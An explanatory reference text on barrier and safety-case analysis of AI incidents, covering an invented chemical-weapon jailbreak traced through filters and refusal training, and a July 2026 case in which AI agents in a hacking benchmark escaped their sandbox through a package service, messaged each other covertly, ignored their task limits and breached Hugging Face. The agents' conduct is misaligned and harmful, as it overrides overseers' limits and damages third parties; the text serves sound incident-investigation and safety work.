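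The requirement for a human act is awkward to apply to AI. When a classifier misjudges a message, no person acts at that moment, so the investigator has to go back to the person who chose the threshold or the training examples.

**Barrier Failure Analysis** has a simpler layout. Investigators draw events and barriers from left to right and list the causes of each barrier's failure underneath it, moving from the immediate cause to the context that made it possible, and then to a cause in the system. Wolters Kluwer's *5 reasons why analysing barrier failures is better than 5-why* (2018) contrasts this with the common practice of asking "why?" five times, where investigators may stop at "warning signs were absent" or continue until they attribute every incident to "poor safety culture". The article, which a consultancy wrote to promote the method, recommends correcting the barrier first and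 the underlying cause later.

Investigators can combine this layout with five labels that *Learning from Incidents* (McCulloch, 2017) defines for barriers in any incident. A *missing* barrier was never fully implemented. A *failed* barrier once worked but then stopped, for instance because someone removed it or it broke down when needed. An *inadequate* barrier worked as specified but did not stop the incident. The other two labels are for barriers that did stop the incident. An *effective* barrier will probably do so again, while an *unreliable* one may not without repairs.

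DNV's barrier-based systematic cause analysis technique (**BSCAT**) applies an older method, SCAT, to each barrier separately. SCAT treats an accident as a row of dominoes. Investigators start from the loss and work back through the event, a direct cause and a basic cause to a *lack of control*, meaning poor standards or a failure to follow them. In Offshore Engineer (2013), DNV's Graham Bennett argued that a single barrier fails for simpler reasons than a whole set does.

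BSCAT investigators can choose causes from a standard chart. For the tank, they might record a disconnected switch as the direct cause, a heavy workload as the basic cause and inadequate planning as the lack of control. Pitblado and Fisher say that DNV designed the technique for supervisors and others with limited experience of investigations. The standard wording makes incidents easier to compare, but a chart made for workplace injuries, fires and explosions probably has no good entry for a model that misreads a request.

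The last three methods therefore give very similar accounts of the disconnected switch and differ mainly in how they draw the events and how much freedom they leave the investigator. There is little evidence that any of them finds causes better than the others. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* found few comparative studies of causal methods, and none that tested how well the resulting models supported causal analysis. Much of the praise for these methods comes from organisations that sell software, training or consultancy for them.

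The labels correspond only roughly to the six states:

| State | Answer in hazard-barrier-target analysis | Tripod Beta | McCulloch's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | It performed its function | Effective | Effective or unreliable |
| Missing | No barrier existed | Missing | Missing |
| Switched off | It was not working as designed | Failed | Failed |
| Bypassed | The design did not cover this route | Missing from this route | Inadequate, or missing from this route |
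| Overcome | The design was inadequate, or it did not work as designed | Failed | Inadequate if it met its specification, otherwise failed |
| Detected without effective action | Part of it did not perform its function | Failed | Usually failed |

BSCAT has no column because its chain consists of causes, and an investigator can record any of the six states alongside them. The "overcome" row shows why a company needs a written specification for each barrier. A filter that misses one dangerous message may still meet its specification if the company expected it to miss one in twenty.

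### The Texas City refinery, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates light and heavy liquid hydrocarbons. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The 52-metre tower overfilled, and liquid ran into a pipe at the top and down to three relief valves. The valves opened and sent the liquid into a *blowdown drum*, a vessel for emergency releases whose vent stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around nearby trailers.

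In *Predicting major hazard accidents by monitoring their barrier systems*, Schmitz, Reniers and Swuste (2021) drew the left half of a bow-tie for the accident. They relied on three published investigations and a book about the disaster, and did not visit the site or interview anyone. Their diagram has six prevention barriers between the restart and the overfilling of the blowdown drum. It would have had four if they had put the top event earlier, at the overfilling of the tower.

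Here are their findings, with the state that fits each barrier:

| Barrier they listed | What happened | State | A finding about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level indicator and control | It could not show how high the liquid was, and misled operators as the tower heated up | Missing, in effect | Its design covered only a limited range |
| Start-up procedure | The crew overfilled the tower and left the outflow closed | Switched off | Managers decided not to proceed with the start-up but did not tell the operators |
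| First high-level alarm | It stayed on throughout, and the operator ignored it | Detected without effective action | Operators overfilled on purpose because a low level could damage equipment |
| Second high-level alarm | It never sounded | Switched off | The night shift did not report the fault |
| High-pressure alarm | It alerted the operator only when the relief valves opened | Detected without effective action | The crew did not know that overfilling could set it off |
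| High-level alarm on the drum | It sounded at the time of the explosion | Missing, in effect | It did not shut the unit down automatically |

Some of these states are debatable. Schmitz and colleagues describe the operator as "bypassing" the procedure, but the procedure required the crew to put the level control on automatic and they left it off, so "switched off" is more precise. The level indicator was physically present, so an investigator who accepted it as a barrier would call it "overcome". The researchers rejected it because its range was too limited to stop the overfilling. They also disregarded the drum alarm, because even a prompt warning would have left about two minutes for a complicated response. Calling these two barriers "missing" directs attention to the unit's designers rather than the crew who ran it that morning.

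The researchers also estimated how much protection the barriers offered. If each of the six cut the risk tenfold, together they would cut it by a factor of a million. Schmitz and colleagues credited the procedure with a factor of 10. They gave the two high-level alarms a factor of 10 between them, because both relied on the same operator. They gave the pressure alarm between 1 and 10, and the other two barriers nothing:

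10 × 10 × (1 to 10) = 100 to 1,000.

They score the remaining protection on a logarithmic scale at 2 to 3 points out of 6, or 33% to 50% of what was intended. These percentages understate the loss, because 3 points represent only a thousandth of the intended risk reduction and 2 points only a ten-thousandth. The operator had reason to believe that all six barriers were in place.

Even the low figure is based on the barriers as the refinery had installed them, not on how they performed on the day. It includes full credit for a procedure the crew did not follow and partial credit for an alarm that was not working. The factors are generic values from an industry guide.

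The causes go well beyond the control room. One operator was responsible for three process units. Separate screens showed the liquid entering and leaving the tower, so it was hard to notice that none was leaving. Training had not covered the danger of overfilling. Schmitz and colleagues sort findings like these into nine organisational factors, such as maintenance, training and communication, and link the factors to each barrier.

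They treat only some of the faults as causes of the accident. They argue that an automatic cut-out that stopped the inflow would certainly have prevented it, but that better-rested operators would most likely have had the same accident. Their claim that barrier management based on their method would "undoubtedly" have prevented the disaster is less convincing, because they were testing the method on an accident whose causes earlier investigators had already found, and Schmitz worked for the fertiliser company that had developed the method.

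### A jailbreak traced through the chat assistant

Suppose police find instructions for a chemical weapon on a suspect's computer, together with the login for an account on the chat assistant. They send both to the company. The company first has to establish the path, because the suspect could have obtained the instructions from a different chatbot or a book. The text matches an answer in the assistant's logs word for word, so the investigators assemble a timeline for that morning:

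- **09:02:** The input filter gives the suspect's first message a danger score of 0.97. The threshold is 0.80, so the software blocks the message.
- **09:10:** A reworded message scores 0.62 and reaches the model, which refuses.
- **09:31:** A third version scores 0.41. The model writes the instructions, and the suspect receives them.
- **09:33:** The monitoring software raises an alert about the account.
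- **Four days later:** A reviewer opens the alert and closes it without suspending the account.

The investigators have to assign each barrier a state for each attempt separately. The input filter blocked the first message and refusal training stopped the second, but the third got past both. Anyone who looked only at the first two attempts would conclude that these barriers worked.

The log has no score from the output filter at 09:31. Because the barriers stood in series, the investigators know that the filter did not stop the answer, but they can't tell which state it was in. An engineer may have switched it off. The answer may have bypassed it by taking a route that it did not cover. Or the answer may have overcome the filter, which judged it harmless, and the logging software failed to record the score.

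The investigators can resolve the question from the settings history, which shows that an engineer turned the filter off at 09:20 to fix a slowdown and back on at 09:50. Without that history, they could check whether the filter had recorded scores for other customers' answers in the same minute. If it had, a general shutdown would be unlikely, but the other two explanations would remain possible.

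Analysts also need records to assess the account review. The police arrested the suspect before any attack, so analysts can't use the series argument to assess the barrier on the path to an attack. The only evidence that the company detected the problem but didn't act effectively is the alert and the reviewer's notes.

| Barrier | Records needed | What investigators cannot decide without them |
|---|---|---|
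| Input filter | The message as the filter received it, its score, the threshold, the filter's version and settings | Whether the filter misjudged the message or never checked it |
| Refusal training | The whole conversation, the company's instructions to the model, the model's version, its answer before filtering | Whether the model refused, or wrote a dangerous answer that the output filter withheld |
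| Output filter | The answer it checked, the score, the threshold, the text that reached the requester, the history of settings | Whether the filter was switched off, bypassed or overcome |
| Account monitoring with enforcement | The alert and its time, when a reviewer opened it, what the reviewer saw, the decision and reasons, the time of any suspension | Whether the software raised no alert, nobody read it, or a reviewer dismissed it |

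The model's original answer is a particularly important record. If the company keeps only what the requester saw, a refusal by the model and a standard apology from the output filter may look the same. Resending the message can't replace the missing record, because the model may answer differently each time.

When a record no longer exists, investigators should list the states that remain possible. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* describes this difficulty with a 1999 fire on the cargo ship *Nanticoke*. Leaking fuel caught fire on a generator, but the ignition source could have been either an exposed tap or an uncovered exhaust manifold. The charting method had no symbol for "or", so the chart attributed the ignition to the generator as a whole. That was accurate, but it hid the two possibilities to test. Similarly, an investigator with no settings history can accurately write "the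 output filter did not stop the answer", but should add "switched off, bypassed or overcome" next to it.

The investigators then ask why each barrier was in the state it was in. An engineer had disabled the output filter and could do so alone because the company required no second approval. The reviewer had 300 alerts to review that week and read only a summary of this one. The company had set no time limit for reviews and had doubled its number of customers without hiring more reviewers. The third message got past the input filter because its score was well below the threshold, which engineers had raised after customers complained about blocked homework questions.

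The investigators can see from the records what the model received and wrote, but not whether it failed to recognise the request as dangerous or recognised the danger and answered anyway. They can therefore confidently classify the refusal training as "overcome" without knowing the immediate cause.

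## From a failed barrier to the claim it defeats

The company behind the chat assistant now knows that its output filter was off when the suspect received the instructions. Suppose it had released the assistant based on a safety case that relied on that filter. The next task is to find out which claims in the safety case were false. An incident *defeats* a claim when it shows that the claim is false. It can also leave a claim unsupported, which means the claim may still be true but nobody has evidence for it. This would happen, for example, if investigators learned that the company had tested an older version of the filter.

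### How a drone safety case connects barriers to claims

NASA researchers needed permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration to fly several drones at once beyond their pilots' sight. Denney, Pai and Whiteside, in *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, describe the bow-ties they drew for these flights. The hazard was drones flying out of sight inside a defined block of airspace. In one diagram, the threat is a crewed aircraft straying into the block, the top event is a loss of safe separation between it and a drone, and the consequence is a midair collision. Each barrier consists of one or more *controls*, smaller measures that work together. The emergency procedures barrier, for instance, includes notifying air traffic control and broadcasting a warning to other pilots.

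The flights needed several bow-ties, and the same events appeared in different roles. An aircraft straying into the block was a threat in one diagram and the top event in another. Denney and colleagues therefore list every event, barrier and control once and connect them in one graph for each hazard. They call the list and graphs together a *safety architecture*. Their software, AdvoCATE, draws a bow-tie around whichever event the analyst chooses as the top event, and each barrier keeps its place in the graph regardless of that choice.

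The software also links hazards and barriers to the arguments for relying on those barriers. A user can go from the surveillance barrier to the evidence that it is fit for purpose, and to the assumptions behind that evidence. The arguments are also diagrams, drawn in *Goal Structuring Notation*, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Clothier, Denney and Pai, in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, use the same flights to arrange such claims in five tiers. One line through them runs roughly like this:

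1. The flights are acceptably safe.
2. The risk of a midair collision is acceptably low.
3. The barriers together deal with an aircraft that strays into the block, because surveillance gives early warning and the drones can then move away.
4. The surveillance barrier detects and tracks all aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position.
5. The radar, a control within that barrier, performs well enough, and people can check that it does.

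An investigator would read these claims in the reverse of the order in which the researchers wrote them, starting from the bottom. If the radar missed an aircraft, the investigator would start at the fifth tier and ask whether each claim above it could still hold. The third-tier claim might, because the drone team also posted observers on the ground who could have seen the aircraft in time.

One barrier often serves several paths. AdvoCATE can show every threat and consequence that a barrier is meant to address across all the bow-ties. Denney and colleagues designed this view for the people who run the barrier, but an investigator could use it to find other paths that the same failure left open. The software also warns the analyst when one control appears twice on a path, because the barriers that share it may not be independent.

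The FAA approved the flights after examining the safety case, which is good evidence that a regulator can work with bow-ties and arguments together. The researchers used the links to plan flights, not to investigate a failure, so the approval isn't evidence that the links help after an accident. The approved safety case also didn't use the five tiers, which the researchers worked out from writing it and other safety cases.

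### The claim that each state defeats

Each barrier state from the investigation corresponds to a different kind of claim:

| What investigators found | Kind of claim it defeats or challenges | Example from the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Existence | "The phone app has an output filter" |
| Switched off | Operating conditions | "The output filter runs whenever the public can use the assistant" |
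| Bypassed | Coverage | "Every answer passes through the output filter, including attached files" |
| Overcome | Strength | "The output filter misses no more than 1% of dangerous answers" |
| Detected without effective action | Response | "A reviewer reads every alert within a day and suspends anyone seeking a weapon" |
| Several barriers failed together | Independence | "A request that gets past the input filter is no more likely than any other to get past refusal training" |

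A barrier that held defeats none of these claims, although one success does little to prove them.

In aviation, Clothier and colleagues separate a control's reliability from its *availability*, the probability that it is ready for use at a given moment. This resembles the distinction between strength and operating conditions. A control that cannot work at night is unavailable then, but it hasn't failed. Similarly, investigators cannot judge how well the output filter recognises dangerous answers from the 30 minutes it was out of service.

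Whether an incident defeats a claim can depend on the claim's exact wording. *Safety Case Management in the United Kingdom Offshore Industry* (Stanley, 2026) gives examples of performance standards for oil and gas installations: a valve must close fully within 30 seconds of a signal, the firewater system must be available 99.5% of the time, and the emergency shutdown may fail once in 1,000 demands. If the company had promised 99.5% availability for its output filter, the filter could be off for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. The outage that let the instructions through would be well within that limit.

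That would be a poor claim for the company to rely on, because the company could have stopped the assistant from answering whenever the filter was off. Clothier and colleagues call this *fail safety*, meaning that a control that fails should end up in a state that limits the harm. A claim that the assistant stops whenever the output filter stops is stronger than any percentage, and a single outage would test it.

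Independence is harder to disprove than the other claims. If the input filter misses 1% of requests and refusal training fails on 10%, independent barriers will still fail together in

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

of attempts, or one in 1,000. Investigators therefore need to find a shared reason for the failures, or show that they coincide more often than this. In the invented incident, the output filter was off for maintenance while the input filter misjudged a message, and these reasons have nothing to do with each other. However, the same rewording got past both the input filter and refusal training. The company should test whether other messages that fool one also tend to fool the other.

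Stanley reports the same weakness in offshore safety cases, which normally rest on the presumption that barriers are independent. People have questioned this presumption since the Macondo blowout. Calculations may allow for common-cause failures within one barrier but leave out those between barriers.

The table is less useful when a safety case doesn't rely on barriers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an *inability* safety case, which relies on what a model cannot do, from one that relies on measures to control a capable model. If a company had argued that its model didn't know how to make a chemical weapon, a jailbreak that produced correct instructions would defeat the argument, but one that produced a useless recipe would not, even though the model had failed to refuse.

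### When a barrier fails but its claim stands

A barrier failure is a single event, while a claim usually covers many occasions and allows for some failures. If the input filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, as the company claims, the chance of at least one miss in 100 comparable attempts is about 63%, so a single miss in those 100 is no reason to reject the claim.

Three misses in 50 attempts are harder to explain. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the others, the probability of three or more misses is one minus the probabilities of none, one and two:

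1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹) − (1,225 × 0.01² × 0.99⁴⁸)
= 1 − 0.6050 − 0.3056 − 0.0756
≈ 0.014, or 1.4%.

The 1,225 is the number of ways to choose two attempts out of 50. If the filter missed 5% of requests, three or more misses would occur about 46% of the time, so the result favors the higher rate. The probability that the company's claim is true also depends on how good the earlier evidence for it was, so the 1.4% figure is not that probability.

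The choice of which attempts to count also affects the result. Suppose 200 people each make 50 attempts. Even if the filter misses only 1% of attempts, as claimed, each person has a 0.014 chance of getting through three or more times, so about three people can be expected to do so (200 × 0.014 = 2.8). An investigation usually begins with an account that caused trouble, which is likely to belong to one of them. Investigators should therefore count attempts and misses across all the accounts, or they may conclude that the filter misses more than 1% when one person was just lucky.

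An adaptive attacker invalidates the calculation. The attacker learns from each refusal and rewords the request, so the fortieth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. The attacker can also reuse any wording that works. Suppose an attacker fails 47 times, succeeds on the 48th attempt, and then succeeds twice more with the same wording. The log contains three misses in 50 attempts, but the attacker found only one weakness. Even without any learning, the chance of finding at least one such weakness in 48 tries is about 38%, so this log is weak evidence against the claim.

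The larger problem is that the company measured its 1% miss rate on requests its testers wrote, but attackers write their own. Twenty misses in 50 real attempts might defeat the claim that the test requests resemble the ones attackers send, while the 1% remains correct for the test requests.

A request that falls outside a claim's scope also doesn't defeat that claim. For example, a request in Welsh doesn't defeat a claim about English, but it can still defeat the higher-level claim that the company had identified every important path to harm. Clothier and colleagues place this kind of coverage in their top two tiers. A company that narrows its claims about individual barriers therefore needs more evidence that the barriers together cover everything.

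A claim can also be false when no barrier has let anything through. If the settings history had shown that the output filter was off on a night when nobody asked for anything dangerous, the claim that the filter always runs would be false.

### The invented jailbreak and a published safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a full argument for a hypothetical assistant much like this one. Its developer uses refusal training, filters inputs and outputs, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks and updates the model and filters every 24 hours to resist newly discovered ones. The main claim, C0, is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from misuse above a set threshold. The argument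 concerns novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by the time it takes to get past them. Paid testers try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long they need. An *uplift model* then converts the delay into risk. Suppose a novice needs answers to 90 requests and makes three a day. Without safeguards this takes 30 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches on day 90 the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would have given on day 30. In symbols,

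p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where r is the number of requests, Q the number made per day, E(r) the extra time, p_pre the chance of success without safeguards, and p_post the chance of success with them. Experts estimate how many people would persist for 90 days. The model combines this estimate with the chance of success, the number of attempts a year and the harm each success would cause.

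The time testers need to get past a safeguard is a better measure than its miss rate against an adaptive attacker, because the testers adapt too. Investigators can also compare that time with how long the attacker took in an incident. In the invented case, the suspect took 29 minutes to get from the first message to the instructions.

If the company had used this safety case, the incident would affect several of its claims:

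| Claim | Content | Status after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place during deployment | Defeated, because an engineer turned one off for 30 minutes |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for those in use | Defeated for the same 30 minutes, if the testers faced a working output filter |
| C2.2.2 | The estimate of how much time bans cost an attacker is cautious | In doubt, because a reviewer left a flagged account open |
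| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests represent what people misusing the assistant would ask | Unknown until someone compares them with the suspect's messages |
| C2.2.1.4 | The average tester is more capable than a novice | Not tested, because the suspect faced weaker safeguards than the testers |
| C2.3 | The estimated risk for the next month is below the threshold | Needs a new calculation |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month | Not yet tested |

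C3 has the clearest fault. Its evidence is the developer's own policies and a judgment that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. In the invented incident, an employee turned the filter off to fix a slowdown. The policies cover testing and the response to rising risk, but not maintenance. The developer would need to change its practice, for example by requiring a second approval, and then cite that change as evidence for a revised C3.

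The suspect's 29 minutes aren't comparable with the testers' times, because the output filter was off for the suspect. Even if the testers had needed days, that wouldn't show they were less capable than the suspect. The company could give the testers an assistant without that filter and see how long they take.

Clymer and colleagues test the filters and refusal training together and assess only the bans separately, so they make no separate claim about how many dangerous answers the output filter catches. With a combined test, the developer doesn't need to assume that the barriers are independent, because any shared weakness will show up as a shorter time. However, if a dangerous answer got past the filter while it was on, investigators could question the combined result but couldn't point to a claim about that filter. A company could get both benefits by using the combined test to estimate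 risk and adding a claim for each barrier to help with diagnosis.

The incident doesn't automatically defeat C0, which is a claim about expected harm and can hold even if a jailbreak succeeds. Clymer and colleagues simulate a much worse event, in which a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on any request, suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need a long time to use the answers. The developer has one month to respond, so C0 still holds. The numbers are illustrative, and they acknowledge that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The invented suspect received the instructions in a single answer, so the company couldn't assume it had three months.

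### Revising the safety case after an incident

Correcting one claim usually means checking others. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls this a "ripple effect" and notes that safety standards require revisions but give little advice on how to make them. In the invented case, correcting C3 requires checking the comparison between tested and deployed safeguards, then the estimated time needed to get past them, and finally the risk estimate. In a long document, links between claims let a reviewer follow this chain without having to remember every paragraph that relied on the filter.

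Clymer and colleagues describe safety cases as an ongoing process. The developer they describe keeps testing after release, lets testers search the internet for new jailbreaks, and must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. They call the month arbitrary and say the right period depends on how quickly harm could follow. A test result triggers this process, whereas a reported jailbreak goes into the next day's update, which may repair the barrier without anyone checking whether the claim about it was true. A developer could close this gap by requiring a review of the affected claims after every confirmed incident.

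Offshore operators already have a rule of this kind. According to Stanley, they must review a safety case at least every five years, and sooner if a material change could affect the prevention of major accidents. Independent inspectors check critical equipment in between. Stanley regards both as snapshots, because equipment can break the day after an inspector leaves. He proposes feeding maintenance records into the bow-tie continuously, so that each repair or breakdown changes the estimated risk. An AI company could feed in its settings history the same way, which would have shown the output filter's outage within minutes.

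*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a broader criticism of safety cases for the most capable AI systems. In established industries, a safety case begins during development and continues until the system is retired. The AI versions are mostly arguments that a finished system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not only because they passed their final tests.

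This matters for revision because a failure may stem from an earlier decision. The invented company had raised the input filter's threshold after customers complained about blocked homework questions. If the safety case recorded only the latest test results, its readers would not learn that the company had traded some protection for convenience. Feakins and colleagues recommend *hazard logs*, running records of each hazard that can also be used to assign the work needed to reduce it. With such a log, the engineers could have linked the threshold change to the claim about the filter's strength on the day they made the change.

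### Arguments too vague to map

All of this assumes that a company has made claims precise enough for an incident to contradict. Many published AI safety arguments don't meet that condition. Feakins and colleagues criticise a template by Goemans and colleagues for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. If such an attack occurred, an investigator could see that the claim was false but not which step in the reasoning had gone wrong.

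They also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. One example is *goal misspecification*, in which developers give a system an objective other than the one they intended. Some authors concentrate on harms that involve billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so it is unclear whether the same fault is a hazard when it causes less damage. Without an answer, a company could dismiss every small incident as irrelevant to its safety case.

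The objection fairly describes many current arguments, but it doesn't show that precise ones are impossible. Clymer and colleagues wrote claims about ordinary safeguards that AI companies already use, and made them specific enough for an invented incident to defeat. The offshore performance standards show how a company could go further by giving each barrier a required function, a response time and a failure rate.

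Investigators can also report that a claim is missing. The invented company had set no time limit for reviewing alerts. If its safety case mentioned only "monitoring for misuse", a review after four days wouldn't contradict it. Investigators should then report that the company relied on a prompt review without ever claiming one. They shouldn't add a 24-hour limit to the old claim and declare it defeated, because with hindsight they could make almost any vague statement look false.

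AI companies would probably do better to write a few precise claims about the barriers they rely on most than to document every safeguard. Stanley estimates that a typical offshore installation lists around 9,000 items as safety-critical, and says the equipment records often don't match the threats in the bow-tie. In drone regulation, *Towards a Rigorous Basis for Specific Operations Risk Assessment of UAS* found inconsistencies in how a process agreed by several national aviation authorities identifies and assesses risk.

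Feakins and colleagues offer their own outline as an improvement. Its main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim, it lists two dangers, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. An investigator could use the outline to record when a control failed. But its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system, so it states no miss rate that a filter's failure could contradict.

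The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more radical objection. He thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's concern is reasonable if a company starts with the conclusion that its system is safe and looks for evidence to fit. But an investigator needs more than test results, which can show that the output filter caught 99% of dangerous answers last spring, but not whether the company was relying on it to be running at 09:31.

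## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, barrier by barrier

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. They were attempting a set of hacking exercises and were looking for something that would help them pass.

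On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the breach, and outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own detailed account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Neither contains a bow-tie or assigns a state to any barrier. The barriers, states and diagrams below are this reference's interpretation of OpenAI's report, not OpenAI's conclusions.

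### The test and the timeline

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. OpenAI runs such tests to measure how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. It could install software from Artifactory, a shared package service that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to fetch the packages. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

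All times are in UTC:

- **12–26 May:** During training runs, agents start leaving notes for one another in the package service. On 26 May they use it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team notices some of the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- **26–27 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over the service. The next day a monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to the run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
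- **4–6 July:** Agents overload the service and it fails. Responders discover the break-in, take the service offline, rebuild it and fix the flaw they have found.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations.
- **8 July:** At 00:06 agents reach a public website through the rebuilt service. Later that day they are exchanging messages through it again.
- **10 July:** An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them.
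- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its production servers and copy four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the breach.
- **19 July:** An alert about the package service leads OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and connects the two incidents.

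The date of the rebuild is uncertain. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day as the technical report, lists the rebuild under 8 July in its timeline. The technical report has the rebuilt service online at 01:16 on 6 July, which fits better with evaluations resuming on 7 July.

### A state for each barrier

The hazard was a large group of agents with strong hacking skills, doing hacking exercises in a closed environment. The threat was an agent that couldn't solve its task and looked elsewhere for a way to pass. Some tasks had no solution, because the weakness the agent was supposed to use could not yield the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to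 come up as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

These are the barriers between that threat and the harm to Hugging Face:

| Barrier | Date | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards | Throughout | Switched off | OpenAI disabled its filters for hacking requests to measure the models' full ability |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Throughout | Missing | OpenAI used it on other work but not on these evaluations |
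| Separation between runs | From May, and again from 8 July | Bypassed | Agents exchanged messages through the package service |
| Direct outbound control | 9 July | Held, then bypassed | It refused one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent went through the package service instead |
| New restrictions on the package service | 6–8 July | Held, then overcome | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but agents succeeded on 8 July through a different flaw |
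| Alerting with the decision to stop | 27 June | Detected without effective action | Staff traced the activity to its source and let the run continue |
| Alerting with the decision to stop | 8–13 July | Not established | OpenAI mentions no alert on these days |
| Hugging Face's access controls | 10–13 July | Overcome | Agents combined real users' credentials with unknown flaws |
| Hugging Face's detection and containment | By 13 July | Held against further access, too late for data already copied | Hugging Face cut the agents off |

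A filter that blocks hacking requests would also have blocked the test, so marking it "switched off" isn't a criticism of OpenAI. Without the filter, OpenAI depended much more on the barriers around the sandbox. Other production safeguards were missing too, such as a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. OpenAI later ran that safeguard on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

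The models' own restraint was another possible barrier. Their instructions limited them to the intended weakness, and Wijk and colleagues found agents acknowledging in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out, but its refusal didn't prevent others from taking part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack spread, over 90% quickly joined in. The agents could also have alerted a human, but Wijk and colleagues found between three and six that considered it and none that tried.

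### The alert of 27 June

Detection worked on 27 June. The monitoring tool picked up unusual activity on the network, and the responders recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The barrier failed at the decision about how to respond. The advice was that the run could continue, and OpenAI gives no reason for it.

Stopping that run alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that broke in belonged to runs that began on 7 July or later. OpenAI would also have had to hold back new runs until it had closed the route. By early July, people in the company knew enough to justify that. One team had seen messages and forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had seen the message board. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. They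 dealt with a compromised server, and the evaluations restarted two days later.

OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account from the same day that they "should have". It is still reviewing the organisational reasons why they didn't.

It is unknown whether the alerting worked between 8 and 13 July. The monitoring tool may not have covered what the agents were doing ("missing"), it may have checked the activity without flagging it as unusual ("overcome"), or it may have raised an alert that nobody followed up ("detected without effective action"). Only the tool's own records could show which of these happened.

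The alert of 19 July came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underneath the package service. OpenAI has since set a standard that responders to its most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An investigator could check future responses against that time limit. Under the same standard, responders should have stopped the run of 27 June if its alert counted as most severe, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

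### Hugging Face's defences

The agents' first credentials belonged to real users, so Hugging Face's login system could accept them even while working correctly. The agents then used previously unknown flaws to get from ordinary accounts to the company's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines).

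Some of the inner barriers held. Hugging Face's systems refused one agent's request for a wider set of secrets, and a change that agents proposed making to private code never reached production. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the intrusion before the two companies were in contact about it.

It is hard to say how much of the attack this containment stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. They think an outside process killed the agents, but they don't know which. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. An analyst who knew only the later date would probably overestimate the containment's effect.

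### One service behind several barriers

The outbound control and the separation between runs had a common-cause failure because both depended on the package service. The service could reach the internet, so agents could use it to get around the outbound control without any defect in the control itself. Every agent could reach the service, so they could also use it to get around the separation between runs, and they stored tools and stolen credentials there for other agents to collect.

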